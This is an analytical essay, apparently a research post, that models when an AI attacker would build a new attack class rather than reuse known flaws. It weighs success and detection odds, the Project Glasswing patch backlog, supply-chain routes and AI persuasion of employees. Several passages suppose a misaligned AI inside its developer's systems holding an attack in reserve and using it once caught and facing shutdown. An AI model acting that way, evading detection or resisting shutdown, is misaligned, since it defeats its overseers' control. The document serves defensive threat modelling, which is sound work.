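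The new class of attack adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success and $1.99 million to the cost of development. It is the better choice when B, the value of success, exceeds $9.95 million, because 20% of B is then more than the added cost. Cheaper development also favors the new class. If success is worth $5 million, halving both development costs is just enough to make the new class the better choice, and cutting them a hundredfold puts it far ahead.

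Neither cheap parallel thinking nor indifference to profit makes a new attack the better choice if the known one is more likely to work. The known attack also costs less, so with a 40% chance of success against 30%, it is the better choice at any value of B.

The last row adds the risk of detection (D), which is 10% for the known method and 60% for the new class. The second figure might be higher because the attacker has never tried the new method on a live system, and it may fail in a way defenders notice. The known method's expected gain is $100 million and its expected loss from detection is $50 million, a net gain of $50 million. For the new class, the expected gain and loss are both $300 million, so the $2 million development cost leaves a net loss of $2 million. Even with free development, the new class would only break even.

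Cheap thinking and high stakes therefore remove cost as a reason to avoid new methods, and the chances of success and detection decide the matter. When F is too small to count, the new class is better only if

(P_new − P_known) · B > (D_new − D_known) · L

In the example, the left side is $200 million and the right side is $250 million. The new class would be the better choice if its chance of detection were less than about 50%. At 5%, a lower chance than the known method's, it would be worth about $273 million. New methods may well be harder to detect than known ones, as with attacks like Spectre, so the 60% chance of detection doesn't apply to new methods in general. The attacker can only guess at the chance because a new method has no track record.

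On these figures, the new class can also be worth developing as a reserve. Suppose a successful attack is worth $5 million and development costs a hundredth of the usual amount. An attacker could try the known method first and use the new class if that failed. If the first failure warned nobody, the combined chance of success would be 37% and the plan would be worth about $1.83 million, more than either method alone. At the full development cost, the attacker wouldn't develop the new class, because it would add $1.35 million of expected gain for $2 million.

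At the highest stakes, an attacker might develop the new method but not use it, because its expected gain only equals its expected loss. But if defenders have already caught the AI and it expects to be shut down whatever it does, it has already lost the $500 million, and the new method is then worth $300 million to it. An AI with such a method in reserve could therefore be most likely to use it just after its developer discovers what it has been doing.

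### How long familiar flaws will last

In the example, the known method's chance of success stays constant, but defenders can lower it by running the same search and fixing the flaws they find. The largest public attempt is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. It gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can find and fix flaws in important software.

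By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. Companies can fix their own code quickly. In three weeks, customers using a new security tool with a less capable model, Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws. Fixes to open-source software, which usually depends on volunteers, have been much slower.

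Coopersmith (2026) quoted Anthropic's May figures for open-source projects in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

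The share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled because maintainers released about three fixes a day while about 21 new reports a day arrived. At three fixes a day, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Anthropic has many more flaws to report, since outside firms have reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws the search has produced. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace.

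VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixed flaws, with just 15 added since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the entries Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher number better reflects how many flaws have a fix. Cornelißen also points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, so the public figures understate how much defenders have fixed.

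Many of the unfixed flaws may be of little use to an attacker. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner weren't security flaws, rated six as low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but that conclusion is too strong, because attackers have always ignored most published flaws, whoever found them, and defenders search for flaws so that they can be fixed before anyone exploits them. One of the two exploited flaws was an SQL injection in Ghost, a publishing program, which is the same long-known kind of flaw as the one in MOVEit.

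VulnCheck's count of duplicates is more worrying. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two on 8 September to more than 1,600 on 2 November. Some of that increase could come from a change in how Anthropic keeps its records. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find it too. If that is right, an attacker with a similar model could find many of the flaws in the backlog without seeing the list.

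### From a fix to an installed fix

The people who fix the flaws are short of time. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from around nine a month to roughly 70. In July, the US government started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports and fixes, and at least five industry projects have similar aims. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

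Cornelißen says that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This saves the maintainers work, but attackers can now read about those flaws before a fix exists. Even minor flaws are useful to an AI that can link several into one attack.

A released fix protects only the systems where people have installed it. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in common Java libraries and adapted the fixes to the older versions companies still run. The firms haven't said which libraries were affected. A company outside their programme has to wait for a public release, which may come later.

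Some owners don't install fixes even when attacks are under way. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a flaw in SonicWall firewalls that ransomware groups have exploited since at least September 2024. That December, at least 48,933 devices were still unpatched and reachable from the internet. Attacks surged again the following summer. Many of the owners had no dedicated security team. An AI attacker would not have needed to find a new flaw to get into one of those networks.

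Schneier expects AI search to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will be able to remove flaws before they release a program. He thinks the danger lies in the transition, while old systems are still in use. His forecast seems right for familiar flaws. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed about 95 publicly catalogued flaws, all of familiar kinds and roughly two-thirds of them memory errors. This kind of search makes known methods less likely to work in the software it covers, but it does little against a class of attack that nobody has described.

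### Well-defended and neglected targets

A known method often has to work against only one program in a network for the attacker to get started. Suppose an attacker can reach 200 programs, and each independently has a chance u of containing a familiar flaw that the attacker can use. If u is 1%, there is an 87% chance that at least one program has such a flaw. Reducing u to 0.1% lowers that chance to 18%. The new class in the worked example had a 30% chance of success. With equal chances of detection and negligible development costs, familiar flaws therefore remain this attacker's better choice until defenders reduce u across the whole network to below about 0.18%, or one program in 560.

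A new kind of attack adds little against a neglected network. If known methods work 90% of the time, even a perfect new method adds only ten percentage points, worth $500,000 when success is worth $5 million. If known methods work 1% of the time, a new one could add up to 99 points, worth nearly $5 million. Good defences therefore increase what an attacker can gain from a new kind of attack, even though they make the target safer overall.

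Some defences make known attacks harder more quickly than patching does. Anthropic's advice to network defenders includes safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough logs, because these help whether or not a particular patch arrives in time. A second proof of identity makes many stolen passwords useless at once. An attacker runs out of known options sooner against such measures than against individual patches.

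An AI attacker may still find an easier way around a target's defences. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence got into several federal departments by hiding malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The operation took great skill, and some of the victims were well defended, but corrupting a supplier's update was already a known kind of attack. The hackers avoided the departments' own defences by exploiting weaker security at a company the departments trusted.

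Strong defences therefore push attackers towards new methods only if the organisation's suppliers and staff are also hard to exploit. A misaligned AI working inside its developer's systems may have an even easier option, because it already has some legitimate access. It might need a new method only for the last barrier between its current access and its target.

### Persuading people

As familiar software flaws become rarer, an attacker can also turn to deceiving people, whose weaknesses can't be patched like software. Deception is at least as old as hacking, and AI makes both cheaper. The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from experiments unrelated to hacking.

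Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each.

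The AI wrote 294-word messages almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The advantage seemed to depend on the number of factual claims in a conversation. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

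In a separate experiment, people talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser about Save the Children and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

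The fading of the effects would hardly matter to an attacker, because an employee only has to stay persuaded long enough to reset a password. The limits on speed and length are a bigger obstacle, because an attacker posing as a colleague can't send 300 words in under a second. Under those limits it would only match the best human persuaders, but it would still be much more persuasive than the average fraudster, and thousands of copies could work at once.

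The experiments are a weak guide to whether the employee would agree. The participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger for pay, and giving away part of a small bonus broke no rule. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that messaging systems increasingly check who is writing. An employee who refuses may also report the attempt. If 1% of employees would comply and 5% of the others would report it, an attacker who approaches them one at a time has only about a 17% chance of success before the first report. Defenders can also use AI. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

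An attacker who is even moderately persuasive might not need a new kind of attack. In the worked example, familiar methods had a 10% chance of success and the new class had a 30% chance. If the attacker also had an independent one-in-three chance of talking somebody into helping, the combined chance of success without the new class would rise to 40%. The new class would then be the worse choice at any stakes, if the risk of detection were the same. But if the organisation required two people to approve any such request, and the attacker had to persuade each of them separately, the chance of persuading both would be one in nine. The combined chance would fall to 20%, and the new class would be more likely to work.
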